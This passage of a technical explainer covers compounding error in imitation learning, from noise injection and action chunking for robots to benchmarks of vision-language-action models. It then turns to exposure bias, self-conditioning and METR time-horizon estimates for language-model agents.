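- The dynamics and both policies are smooth, and no policy reacts too steeply to a change in the state.
- The noise stays below a limit set by the smoothness.

They measure the squared differences between the learner's run and the expert's, in both states and actions, with a cap of 1 per step. The total is at most

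K × (H/σ²) × (squared demonstration error on the mixed recordings),

where σ is the size of the noise and K does not depend on H. As with well-spread expert data, a constant error per step gives quadratic growth. A finer analysis suggests that the extra factor of H becomes unimportant once there is enough data.

The noise works because it enters through the machine's actions, as the learner's errors do. It therefore moves the machine furthest in the directions where those errors would grow fastest, so the expert demonstrates the most corrections there. It produces few examples in directions that are hard to disturb, but errors also grow slowly there. In the two-system construction of Simchowitz and colleagues, for example, noise would push the coordinate p away from zero, and the recordings would show the two experts responding in opposite ways.

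On HalfCheetah, this single round of noisy recordings did about as well as DAgger and DART, which used five rounds each. On a simulated humanoid, it was more reliable than either. DAgger sometimes performed poorly there because the learner's own runs were poor, and DART because its noise became too strong. Zhang and colleagues conclude that near-optimal imitation does not require querying the expert repeatedly.

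That conclusion depends on the learner staying close to the expert's path. The theorem assumes that training can reach low error on the mixed recordings. If the policy class cannot represent the expert, the learner may end up far outside the region the noise covers, where DAgger can still collect labels. Noise can also make the demonstrations fail. At the humanoid's noise limit, the recordings kept about 80% of their full length because the figure sometimes fell over. Zhang and colleagues caution that uniform noise may be unsuitable for robots doing very delicate work.

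### Why action chunking can help

Action chunking needs no new recordings, and the exponential lower bound for stable systems does not apply to it.

Suppose an arm with a low-level controller loses a tenth of any offset x at each step without further input, so that x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + u(t), where u is the policy's command. If every recording has x = 0 and u = 0, the policy u = 0.3x fits the recordings perfectly, but when it controls the arm, any offset grows by a factor of 1.2 at each step.

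Now let the learner predict a chunk of actions, assuming that its offset will halve at each step. Starting from an offset x, the chunk is 0.3x, 0.15x, 0.075x and so on. The prediction is wrong, but these actions soon become small, and the arm's natural stability does the rest. After a chunk of ℓ steps, the offset is

(1.75 × 0.9^ℓ − 0.75 × 0.5^ℓ) x.

| Chunk length ℓ | Change in the offset over one chunk | 1 mm offset after 48 steps |
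|---|---|---|
| 1 | × 1.20 | 6.3 m |
| 4 | × 1.10 | 3.2 mm |
| 8 | × 0.75 | 0.2 mm |

Chunks of six steps or more make the closed loop stable. The policy still reacts wrongly to an offset, but less often, and the effect fades between reactions.

Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They assume that the machine is incrementally stable in the open loop, that the policies don't react too steeply, and that a stable policy could produce the predicted chunk in some stable, possibly inaccurate, model of the machine. If the chunk is long enough, the squared gap between the learner's run and the expert's is at most a constant times the squared demonstration error, regardless of the horizon. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the other constants. With ρ = 0.9, doubling the damping that a policy's reactions need adds about seven steps to the required length.

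They tested this on a variant of Simchowitz and colleagues' construction, with 100 recordings and chunks of 1 to 16 actions. Every policy matched the training data almost perfectly, but errors still grew exponentially when feedback was frequent. Chunking reduced this growth.

A second experiment used a difficult simulated task in which a robot arm hangs up a tool. Because the expert was a deterministic program and the learner saw the full state, chunking could not have helped by compensating for hidden information or inconsistent demonstrations. The researchers separately varied how many actions the network predicted and how many the robot carried out before the next prediction. Predicting more actions helped somewhat, but carrying out more of them raised the success rate far more. The success rate fell again when chunks became too long.

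Simple chunking failed badly on HalfCheetah, which has no low-level controller to stabilise it. The theorem does not cover systems without such a controller, and they need better data instead.

Noise injection and chunking can also interfere with each other. Noise improved the tool-hanging policy too, but with long chunks, the network has to predict the expert's responses to disturbances that have not happened yet. These otherwise useful corrections look random from the state at the start of the chunk, so they add noise to the training targets.

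### Chunks in a gust

The robot makes no observations while it carries out a chunk, so it can't respond to a disturbance until the chunk ends. Take the craft from the earlier sections, with x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w and an expert that halves any offset. Suppose a gust pushes it 2 metres sideways during the first step of an eight-step chunk. A policy that observes at every step starts correcting immediately, and the offsets add up to 4 metres over the following steps. The chunked policy carries out seven more actions before observing again, which takes about a third of a second at 20 decisions per second, and its offsets add up to 18 metres.

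A steady wind carries the craft further off course when the chunks are longer. Suppose the learner copies the expert's still-air sequences exactly and the wind pushes the craft 1 metre per step. If the learner takes a new observation at every step, the craft settles 2 metres off course. With four-step chunks, the offset swings between about 3.1 and 4.3 metres, and with eight-step chunks, between 4 and 8 metres.

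Long action chunks do less harm on a machine that is stable by itself. On the arm, a 2-metre displacement would shrink to less than 1 metre over seven uncorrected steps. Even there, success rates in the tool-hanging task fell at the longest chunks without any added disturbance. A chunk of 32 actions lasts about one and a half seconds, and small prediction errors alone can make it fail. The best chunk length in a calm laboratory may therefore be too long outdoors.

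If the change affects the gain instead, chunking can limit the error. With a gain of 5, the expert's rule multiplies the craft's offset by −1.5 at each step, or by about 26 over eight steps. A single eight-step chunk of the expert's still-air actions multiplies it by only about −4. Control is still unstable, but the offset grows more slowly because the policy overcorrects less often.

The stability part of Zhang and colleagues' proof does not assume an accurate model, so it also applies to a changed machine that remains open-loop stable. But the necessary chunk length may change. If the arm's gain rises from 1 to 5, the learner in the example needs chunks of at least 15 steps instead of 6. The guarantee of low error doesn't carry over in the same way, because the error was measured on training data from the old dynamics.

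### Old corrections under new dynamics

DAgger and noise injection teach the learner what the expert would do off course, but the expert's answers were right for the dynamics during training. If DAgger collects the expert's label for every offset in still air, the learner copies the expert perfectly but still settles 2 metres off course in the steady wind. ALVINN's shifted images have a similar weakness, because the steering model assumes that a given steering direction takes the van to a given point, which may be false on ice.

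The training data can also cover the wrong states. DAgger collects the states that the learner reaches under the old dynamics, but the learner may reach different states when the dynamics change. Adding noise to the demonstrations prepares the learner only for disturbances about as large as those recorded.

Running DAgger again in the wind only partly corrects the policy, because DAgger keeps all its old data. If the expert adapts to the wind, the new labels are u = −x/2 − 1, while the old labels for the same offsets are u = −x/2. With equal amounts of each, training on squared error gives the average, u = −x/2 − 0.5. This policy settles 1 metre off course in the wind and 1 metre off on the other side in still air. If nine tenths of the data is old, the offset in the wind is still 1.8 metres.

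Discarding the old data works if the change is permanent. If the wind comes and goes, the policy needs a wind sensor or, like RAPTOR's student, a memory of how the craft responded to its recent actions.

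## Long manipulation tasks with current robot models

A robot arm making an espresso carries out thousands of commands, but the task has only a few stages, such as grinding the beans, tamping the grounds and fitting the filter holder into the machine. Robot developers now often use vision-language-action models for such tasks. Their success rate depends on how reliably the models complete each stage and whether they can recover from a mistake.

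### From an instruction to arm movements

The robotics company Physical Intelligence describes a typical model, π0.6, in *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025). It combines an image-and-text model of four billion parameters with a network of 860 million parameters that generates movements. The company trains it on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots, mixed with material from the web, and then on demonstrations of the task it has to perform. In use, the model works in a loop:

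1. It receives camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction such as "make me an espresso".
2. It outputs the next step as text, for instance "pick up the coffee cup". This happens less often than the other steps.
3. The movement network starts from random numbers and refines them into a chunk of joint angles and gripper commands, at 50 commands per second.
4. The robot carries out commands from the chunk, and the loop starts again.

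A large model trained only on demonstrations is still a cloned policy. Chunking limits how often a wrong reaction can feed back into the movement, but it doesn't teach the model to recover from a mistake, and demonstrations rarely include recoveries. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RaC*, examined a 1% sample of DROID, a widely used collection of robot recordings, and found a recovery in only 3.68% of the episodes.

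### Multiplying the stages

If a task has ten stages and the robot completes each with probability 0.95, independently of the others, it completes the whole task with probability 0.95^10, or about 60%. With twenty stages, the probability drops to about 36%. To complete the ten-stage task 90% of the time, the robot must complete each stage about 99% of the time, so its failure rate per stage has to fall from 5% to about 1%.

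One of Hu and colleagues' policies hung a shirt on a rack in 78.3% of 60 trials. The task has five stages, so this corresponds to an average success rate of about 95% per stage. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that a model called ABot-M0 succeeded in 92% of runs on the long-task suite of LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks for one robot arm, and in 97 to 100% on the other three suites.

Multiplying the success rates of a task's stages gives the exact rate for the whole task only if each stage's rate counts just the runs that reached that stage. Physical Intelligence reports that its best model folded a cardboard box in about 90% of runs and labelled it in about 90%. Multiplying these gives 81%, but the company reports about 90% for the whole task. The same failed runs probably count against both figures, since the robot cannot label a box it never folded.

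Success rates from separate tasks can also be misleading. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that a model could put a bowl on a stove and turn on the stove as separate tasks, but consistently failed when given one instruction to do both. Multiplying the two success rates would have predicted frequent success. The first stage had left the robot in a situation that neither set of demonstrations covered, and the combined instruction was also new.

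### Retries and recovery data

Retries break the product rule in the robot's favour. Suppose an attempt at a stage succeeds with probability p, and a failed attempt leaves the robot able to try again with probability r. Given enough time, the chance of completing the stage is

p + (1 − p)rp + (1 − p)²r²p + … = p / (1 − (1 − p)r).

The table applies this to a task with five stages and p = 0.8.

| Chance that a failed attempt allows another, r | Success per stage | Success over five stages |
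|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 89% | 55% |
| 0.9 | 98% | 88% |

The robot is no better at a single attempt in the last row than in the first. The formula assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success, but a robot that repeats the same mistake from the same position gains nothing from trying again.

Hu and colleagues designed their method, RaC, to teach retrying. A person watches the policy run and takes over when failure seems imminent. The person first moves the robot back to a familiar position and then completes the current stage, after which the run ends. In HG-DAgger, the person would usually continue the task without going back first. The policy trains on both the return and the completion by ordinary imitation. Going back is often easier to learn than completing the stage, because many positions are good enough to start from but few count as finished.

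The shirt-hanging policy used 5 hours of data, while an earlier system, ALOHA Unleashed, used about 89 hours and achieved a 75.0% success rate on a similar task. The two success rates are statistically indistinguishable, and the robots and set-ups differed, so the comparison is evidence that the policy needed less data, but not that it performed better. In a more controlled comparison on their own robot, the researchers found RaC at least twice as data-efficient as collecting additional full demonstrations. It also outperformed HG-DAgger.

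Policies from later rounds of training retried more often and succeeded more often. They were also trained on more data, so this correlation doesn't prove that the retries caused the improvement. Retrying had the expected drawback in simulated tests, where successful runs took longer.

### Learning from the robot's own attempts

Physical Intelligence goes further by training on the robot's failures as well as its successes. Its method, RECAP, produces the model π∗0.6 as follows:

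1. The robot attempts the task many times. People label each attempt as a success or a failure, and sometimes take over to correct it.
2. A second model learns to predict how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for attempts that will fail.
3. These predictions give each action a score for how much better or worse things went than expected.
4. The policy trains on all the recordings, with an extra text input that marks each action as "positive" or "negative" according to its score. When the robot works, this input is set to "positive".

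The method always treats human corrections as positive. Amin and colleagues do not rely on corrections alone, because taking over disrupts the task and people cannot reliably improve subtle qualities such as speed. The method can favour actions that turned out better than the demonstrations, whereas DAgger's theory assumes that the expert's labels are good enough to copy.

When making espresso and folding varied laundry, the final model completed more than twice as many tasks per hour as a version trained on demonstrations of the task but not on the robot's own attempts. Its failure rate was about half as high. Much of the increase in tasks per hour must have come from shorter attempts, because even a drop in failures from 40% to 20% of runs would have raised successes by only a third.

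Results on the other tasks also improved:

- **T-shirts and shorts:** two rounds of 300 unassisted attempts increased the number folded per hour by 50%.
- **Boxes:** output fell after the first round of training but doubled after the second. Each round had 600 unassisted attempts and 360 with human corrections. Most remaining failures were runs that exceeded the time limit, which is 10 minutes per box.
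- **One T-shirt, collar up:** the earlier policy often folded the shirt with its collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the new one succeeded 97% of the time.

The company also says the robot made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours. These are all the company's own claims about tasks it chose, and the paper cites no outside replication. Because the practice took place on real robots, the model could adapt to their dynamics. The measured tests varied the task and materials but did not deliberately change how the arms respond to commands.

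### Blind trials of large behaviour models

Robot experiments are often too small to detect modest differences. Even with 50 runs, a policy whose true success rate is 50% can easily score from 36% to 64%. Toyota Research Institute addressed this problem in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). It trained large behaviour models, its name for policies that learn many tasks, on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations. It then fine-tuned them on individual tasks and compared them with policies trained from scratch on a single task.

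The design had several safeguards:

- Evaluators did not know which policy was controlling the robot, and the policies ran in random order.
- Every policy faced the same starting conditions. On real robots, evaluators arranged the objects to match an image laid over the camera view.
- Each policy normally had 50 real or 200 simulated runs per task and condition.
- The statistical tests for success rates limited the chance of a false difference between policies to 5% per task, after allowing for multiple comparisons.
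- Other staff rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 real runs and disagreed about success in 2.3% of them.

Success rates fell on most tasks under distribution shift, but training on many tasks helped more under shift than in familiar conditions. Across 16 simulated tasks, a model trained on many tasks and then fine-tuned was significantly better than the single-task policy on 3 tasks in familiar conditions and on 10 under shift. On real robots, it was significantly better on 2 of 3 tasks in familiar conditions and 2 of 5 under shift. It also needed less data to learn a new task. When the task was setting a breakfast table, a model fine-tuned on 15% of the demonstrations got further than a single-task policy trained on all of them.

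The fine-tuned model did worse on one simulated task in each condition. When the robot had to turn a cup upside down in familiar conditions, it never left its starting position in 89 of 200 runs. This did not happen under changed conditions, and the institute does not explain why.

The statistics cover one trained copy of each policy, so they do not measure how much results would vary if training were repeated. After the tests, the institute discovered a data-processing error that may have affected the models without fine-tuning. No outside group took part in the comparison. The real-world shifts involved the objects or the robot station, so the study does not isolate the effects of mass, friction or delay.

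### Changes in what the robot sees and where it starts

LIBERO's usual tests are easy to pass by memorising. Zhou and colleagues point out that the tests repeat the training tasks with the objects in almost the same positions. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) made larger changes to the tests, one type at a time. The table gives success rates for three of the ten models they tested.

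| Change | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 97.1% | 95.2% |
| Camera viewpoint | 15.8% | 59.7% | 4.3% |
| Robot's starting pose | 6.6% | 37.2% | 50.3% |
| Object layout | 70.4% | 77.1% | 34.3% |
| Lighting | 79.6% | 85.8% | 59.1% |
| Background | 78.5% | 92.4% | 80.0% |
| Image noise | 79.4% | 76.7% | 25.3% |
| Rewritten instruction | 61.0% | 81.5% | 71.8% |

Of the two changes combined in the layout tests, adding irrelevant objects did little harm to several models, but moving the target object did much more. Zhou and colleagues found that OpenVLA and π0 failed completely once an object had moved more than 0.2 simulator length units. A later model, π0.5, did not fail completely until about 0.4. The robots often reached for the place where the object had been during training, even when the researchers had removed the object.

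A model may tolerate a rewritten instruction because it ignores instructions, one of the shortcuts described earlier. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on one LIBERO suite with no instruction at all as it had with one. When Fei and colleagues changed the instruction to name a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero. Blacking out every image also reduced success to nearly zero, so the models did use their cameras.

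When the researchers applied changes in pairs, OpenVLA-OFT consistently succeeded less often than it would have if the changes had acted independently. For example, two independent changes that each reduced success from 100% to 80% would together reduce it to 64%.

They also retrained one version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 runs with similar changes. Its overall score on the perturbed tasks rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. Success with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but success from a new starting pose rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

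Newer models do better. *RoboSeed* reports that ABot-M0 scores 80.0% on LIBERO-Plus without extra training, against 96.8% on the original tasks. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% for its own model, against 98.2% on the original tasks. That model scores 96.2% from new starting poses, so at least one model now handles them well. It still fails about seven times as often on the altered tasks as on the original ones, and changed viewpoints remain difficult for it.

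A success rate can also hide changes in behaviour. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) found that altering the camera, starting pose or sensor readings often changed how long successful runs took and how jerkily the arm moved.

### Changes in how the robot moves

None of the LIBERO-Plus changes affects the dynamics, so the arm still responds to each command as it did in the demonstrations. A moved camera changes what the policy observes, and a moved object or new starting pose changes the state it starts from.

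*LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests both visible changes and faults in how the robot carries out commands. It keeps the tasks the same but alters the robot's set-up in eleven ways, each at five levels of severity. Average success across eight models fell from 93.2% to 76.7% at the middle level and 50.9% at the highest. The next table shows averages over all five levels for some of the changes.

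| Change | π0.5 | OpenVLA-OFT | X-VLA | Cosmos Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9% | 96.6% | 97.6% | 97.3% |
| Camera moved | 74.2% | 59.0% | 29.5% | 77.4% |
| Movements 5–50% too strong or weak | 93.2% | 91.0% | 96.8% | 87.6% |
| Movements rotated by 2–25° | 75.1% | 67.3% | 96.8% | 78.1% |
| Control rate of 5–100 per second instead of 20 | 84.6% | 66.1% | 55.7% | 41.9% |

Changing the strength of movements corresponds to changing the craft's gain in the earlier sections. The halving rule easily tolerates a gain that is 50% too high or low, so the small losses are unsurprising. It would also tolerate a 25-degree rotation, since each step would still reduce an offset to 59% of its size. The larger losses from rotation suggest that most of these models correct their course less reliably than the halving rule does.

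Rotating the movements hardly affects X-VLA. It outputs a target position for the hand, while most of the other models output a change from the current position. Cui and colleagues suggest that a fixed target lets the robot keep correcting the remaining error. But X-VLA was among the worst models when the camera moved, so a model that is robust to one kind of change may not be robust to another.

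Training on varied images also does not prepare a policy for a fault that leaves the images unchanged. OFT-Plus, a version of OpenVLA-OFT with extra training on LIBERO-Plus changes, scored 78.7% with a moved camera, much higher than the original model. With rotated movements it scored 66.3%, slightly below the original.

Worn joints are another such fault. In *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults*, Jo, Kwon and colleagues (2026) increased the simulated friction in one joint at a time to between 150 and 300 times its normal value. These faults are severe, though the researchers consider the tasks still physically possible. At 150 times normal friction, the success rate of π0.5 fell from 96.6% to an average of 61.4%, ranging from 9.6% to 87.9% depending on the joint. At 300 times, the average was 55.1%.

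Another of their experiments shows how changed dynamics lead to compounding error. They locked a joint for part of a run and then released it. The longer the joint was locked, the less often the policy completed the task afterwards, even though the arm worked normally again. The fault had moved the robot into states from which the policy could not recover.

Training π0.5 with noisy commands did not help. The resulting model scored 59.4% at the lower friction value, slightly worse than the ordinary model. A stiff joint causes the same kind of error repeatedly, whereas random noise pushes the arm in different directions from step to step. The researchers' own method infers the fault from recent joint movements and adjusts the commands, much as RAPTOR's student infers a drone's properties. It raised success from 61.4% to 66.6%, but most of the loss remained.

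*Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors* (2026) simulates a range of faults together, including loose gears and flexible joints. In one scenario, the looseness in the gears triples during a run, so a single adjustment at the start would not be enough.

An object's weight also changes the dynamics. *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (2026) made familiar LIBERO objects heavier without changing their shape, and indicated the extra weight in the instruction or image. Six models changed their movements, but the researchers traced this to the different wording or pixels, not to the weight.

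Throwing depends even more on physical properties. In *PhyDEX*, Vo, Hanyu and colleagues (2026) tested current models on simulated throwing tasks, and every model succeeded less than 3% of the time overall. Supplying the true physical properties substantially improved throws of uniform objects at a single fixed target, so missing information was part of the problem, at least in this simple case.

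### Delays and moving objects

A large model needs time to compute its next action chunk, during which the world may change. In *VLALagBench* (2026), a delay of 200 milliseconds reduced π0.5's success rate by only a few percentage points when the target was almost still. When the target moved at 10 centimetres per second, a delay of 100 milliseconds reduced success at setting an object down from 71.5% to 40.5%. Success at grasping fell less, from 86.5% to 74.0%. The target moves only one centimetre during that delay, but setting an object down evidently leaves less room for error than grasping it.

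If nothing moves while the robot waits, its last observation remains correct, which explains why some tests find that delay has no effect. *vla.cpp* (2026) reports 9 or 10 successes in 10 runs on ALOHA, a two-armed system, with added delays of up to two seconds. Ten runs are also too few to reveal a small decline.

Longer chunks mean fewer pauses, but the robot also acts for longer without feedback. In another test from *vla.cpp*, a policy succeeded in 49 of 50 runs when the robot carried out 16 actions per chunk, but in only 19 of 50 runs when it carried out 50 actions per chunk.

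Developers can avoid the pauses by computing the next chunk while the robot is still moving. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025) tests this approach on real robots with up to 200 milliseconds of added delay. Averaging overlapping chunks instead made the robot shake so much at these delays that it triggered its protective stop.

Even without pauses, the robot can miss a change that occurs during a chunk. In *SR-VLA* (2026), moving an object by 5 centimetres partway through a chunk reduced π0.5's success rate from 97.8% to 72.2%. A version that spent much less time waiting between chunks had the same drop.

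## Language models and long chains of steps

The dynamics of a language model are much simpler than those of a robot. The state is the text so far, the action is the next *token* (a word or part of a word), and the next state is the old text with that token added. Because this rule is fixed, long answers show compounding error without any change in dynamics, at least until the model uses tools whose responses it does not control.

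### Next-token training as imitation

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in human-written text. This is behaviour cloning with the log-loss, in which the writers are the experts and their documents are the recordings.

During this training, the preceding tokens always come from the document. When the model writes an answer, a growing share of the preceding tokens are ones it generated itself. Researchers call this mismatch *exposure bias*. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) analysed it as an imitation-learning problem in *Why Exposure Bias Matters* and found that errors accumulate and make the generated text worse. They also explained why perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, doesn't capture this accumulation. Perplexity on human text is a form of demonstration error, because each prediction is based on words that a person wrote.

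### The (1 − e)ⁿ argument

In March 2023, the machine-learning researcher Yann LeCun argued that exposure bias makes long answers unreliable in principle. *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, a Japanese page, reproduces the posts in which he set out the reasoning. Let e be the probability that any one token leaves the tree of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ.

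This is the same calculation as for the learner that errs independently at 1% of its steps. With e = 0.001, an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens almost never. LeCun wrote that training can make e smaller but cannot remove the problem. He also stated on his slide, quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, that the formula assumes independent errors. Sawtell-Rickson (2025) reports in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun conceded in a 2024 interview that this is a strong assumption.

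The formula can be rewritten without assuming that errors are independent. Let e(t) be the probability that token t leaves the tree of correct answers, given that all earlier tokens stayed inside it. The probability of a correct answer is then exactly the product of the terms 1 − e(t). This product shrinks exponentially with the answer's length if e(t) stays above some fixed positive level, but it may not if e(t) falls as the answer goes on.

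The risk also differs between questions, which an average does not show. Suppose a model never errs on half of its questions and errs with probability 0.002 per token on the other half. The average is again 0.001, but 57% of its 1,000-token answers are correct, instead of the 37% expected if every question had the same risk. At 10,000 tokens, 50% are still correct.

Correction matters even more. Suppose each token introduces an error with probability 0.001, and each later token corrects an existing error with probability 0.01. As the answer gets longer, the chance that it is correct when it ends levels off at 0.01/(0.01 + 0.001), or about 91%. One could defend the formula by counting an answer with a corrected slip as one that never left the tree, but e would then cover only errors that the model will not correct, and it may be far smaller than the rate of visible slips.

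*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) accepts the algebra but treats whether errors are independent and unrecoverable as an empirical question, to be settled by testing trained systems that check their answers. A contributor to the discussion of *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* disputes the step that equates leaving familiar states with making a mistake, arguing that text can be unlike anything in the training data and still be coherent and true.

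### When the model cannot represent its source

Next-token training does not force the error rate e to stay constant as answers get longer. Foster and colleagues' log-loss result implies that training on long documents tends to reject a model with a constant error rate if the class of models contains the source of the text. That condition fails in practice because no real network can represent everything behind human writing, such as calculations that the writer did on another sheet of paper.

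Rohatgi and colleagues showed that, in this misspecified case, next-token training can produce a model whose error is larger than that of the best available model by a factor of order H, the length of the text. In a toy example, one document in 100 consists entirely of random characters, and the other 99 are flawless. Each model in the class has a single adjustable number q, the probability of writing a random character at each position, regardless of what came before. Otherwise it writes perfectly.

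The best choice is q = 0, which reproduces 99% of the documents, but it assigns the random documents zero probability, so its log-loss is infinite. The loss is lowest at q = 0.01, because 1% of the characters in the corpus are random. This model writes ten clean characters in a row about 90% of the time, so its failure rate is about ten times that of the best model. It writes 1,000 clean characters in a row 0.004% of the time. LeCun's formula describes this model exactly, with e = 0.01.

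A modern language model would avoid this failure, because the first few characters reveal which kind of document it is reading. Rohatgi and colleagues question whether one of their two measures of misspecification is meaningful for training on large collections of text, so the theorem doesn't show how large the effect is in practice.

### Carrying out a plan that someone else wrote

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested directly whether the error rate per step stays constant. They separated *execution*, carrying out steps, from *planning*, deciding what the steps should be. The model receives a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn it receives one or more of these words and has to look up their numbers and add them to a running total. Because the words specify the steps, the model doesn't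 have to plan, and the dictionary contains all the knowledge it needs.

If every step succeeds with the same probability p and no error is ever corrected, a model completes H steps with probability s when

H = ln s / ln p.

For a success rate of s = 50%, a model with 99% accuracy per step can handle a task of 69 steps, and one with 99.9% accuracy can handle 693. A gain of less than one percentage point therefore makes the task ten times longer. Sinha and colleagues use this to argue that slow progress on short tests can hide fast progress on long tasks.

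The first experiment used open models of 4 to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with one word per turn and no reasoning before the answer. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, although the task required no extra knowledge.

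Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was already wrong. The fall therefore reflects new mistakes, not just old ones carried forward.

### Errors that lead to more errors

The fall in accuracy could be due to the growing length of the text, the mistakes in it, or both. To separate the two effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that had a chosen error rate, then measured the model's accuracy at turn 100.

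The models in the first experiment were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start even when their history contained no errors, so length alone reduced accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in a model's history rose, an effect the researchers call *self-conditioning*. Three models with over 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but they too became less accurate when the history contained errors.

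Sinha and colleagues suggest that the models are continuing the text in the most likely way. If so, self-conditioning may be accurate imitation. Suppose 90% of the writers in a corpus get 1% of their sums wrong and the other 10% get 20% wrong. The chance that the first sum in a document is wrong is 2.9%. After one wrong sum, the writer is probably one of the careless ones, so the chance that the next sum is wrong rises to 14%. A perfect model of this corpus would show the same rise after its own mistake, because it would treat the mistake as evidence about the writer, much as the earlier learner treated its own actions as evidence about the wind. Training on more text from the same writers would not prevent this.

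Reasoning before answering removed the effect in the models tested. The Qwen3 "thinking" models learned through reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same whatever the error rate in the history, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may have made the models aim for a correct result instead of a likely continuation, or that each turn may have been a fresh start because the reasoning from earlier turns was no longer in the text.

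Some further tests support the fresh-start explanation:

- Showing ordinary models only their most recent turns reduced self-conditioning. This works for a running total, but not for a task that depends on details from much earlier.
- Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect.
- Telling models to recheck their earlier total helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the checks used up the space for text sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors in the check itself.

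Reasoning also allowed models to complete far more steps in a single turn. Without it, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add more than six numbers at once. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 120 steps at the required 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432, and GPT-5 completed 2,176. Newer models have since replaced all of these. If GPT-5 had a constant error rate and never corrected itself, 80% success over 2,176 steps would mean about one error in 10,000 steps.

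Keeping a running total is a narrow test, and correcting a mistake doesn't improve the score. The researchers therefore also read records of failed runs from three more realistic tests of *agents*, meaning models that act through tools or other software. They judged that about 20% of the failures in GAIA, 33% in WebShop and 48% in ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. These estimates are subjective, and because the researchers didn't inject errors into these runs, they couldn't tell whether an agent was misled by its own mistakes or kept failing because the task was too hard for it.

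### A half-life for AI agents

The same arithmetic can describe whole tasks. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, gives agents software tasks and records how long each task takes a skilled person. An agent's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which METR's fitted curve predicts success half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time. If h is its 50% horizon, it completes a task of length t with probability

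S(t) = 2^(−t/h).

If an agent's failure rate is constant over time, doubling the length of a task squares its chance of success. The 80% horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time, is then ln 0.8/ln 0.5 = 0.322 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of it. Ord suggested that long tasks may consist of many subtasks, where failing any one means failing the whole task, and that agents may not be very good at recovering from mistakes.

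Claude 3.7 Sonnet fitted the model fairly well, but Claude Opus 4.5 did not. The forum discussion *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* quotes METR's figures for Opus 4.5. The table compares these figures with the results for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, from METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

| Model and data | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
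|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction for a constant failure rate | h | 0.32h | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, original tasks | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, original tasks | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, enlarged task set | 11 h 59 min | just over 1 h | about 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, all tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | 9 h | over 2 h | over 0.22 |

If Opus 4.5 had a constant failure rate, its 80% horizon would have been 93 minutes. Its 50% horizon is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. If the 50% horizon were at the bottom of that range and the 80% horizon stayed the same, the ratio of its 80% horizon to its 50% horizon would be 0.25, the same as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

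### What the gap between the horizons means

METR calculates both the 50% horizon, h, and the 80% horizon from a single curve, S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), so the 80% horizon is always h × (1/4)^(1/β). A few failures on very easy tasks flatten the whole curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. The last row of the table shows how large this effect is. METR also found that an error in its calculations had made all the curves slightly too flat until March 2026, including the one behind its published figures for Opus 4.5.

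Differences between tasks can produce a small ratio even if the failure rate within each task is constant. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 18 hours on 60% of tasks and 30 minutes on the other 40%, with the same mix at every length. Its 50% horizon is then about 4 hours 46 minutes and its 80% horizon about 28 minutes, almost exactly the figures for Opus 4.5. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote.

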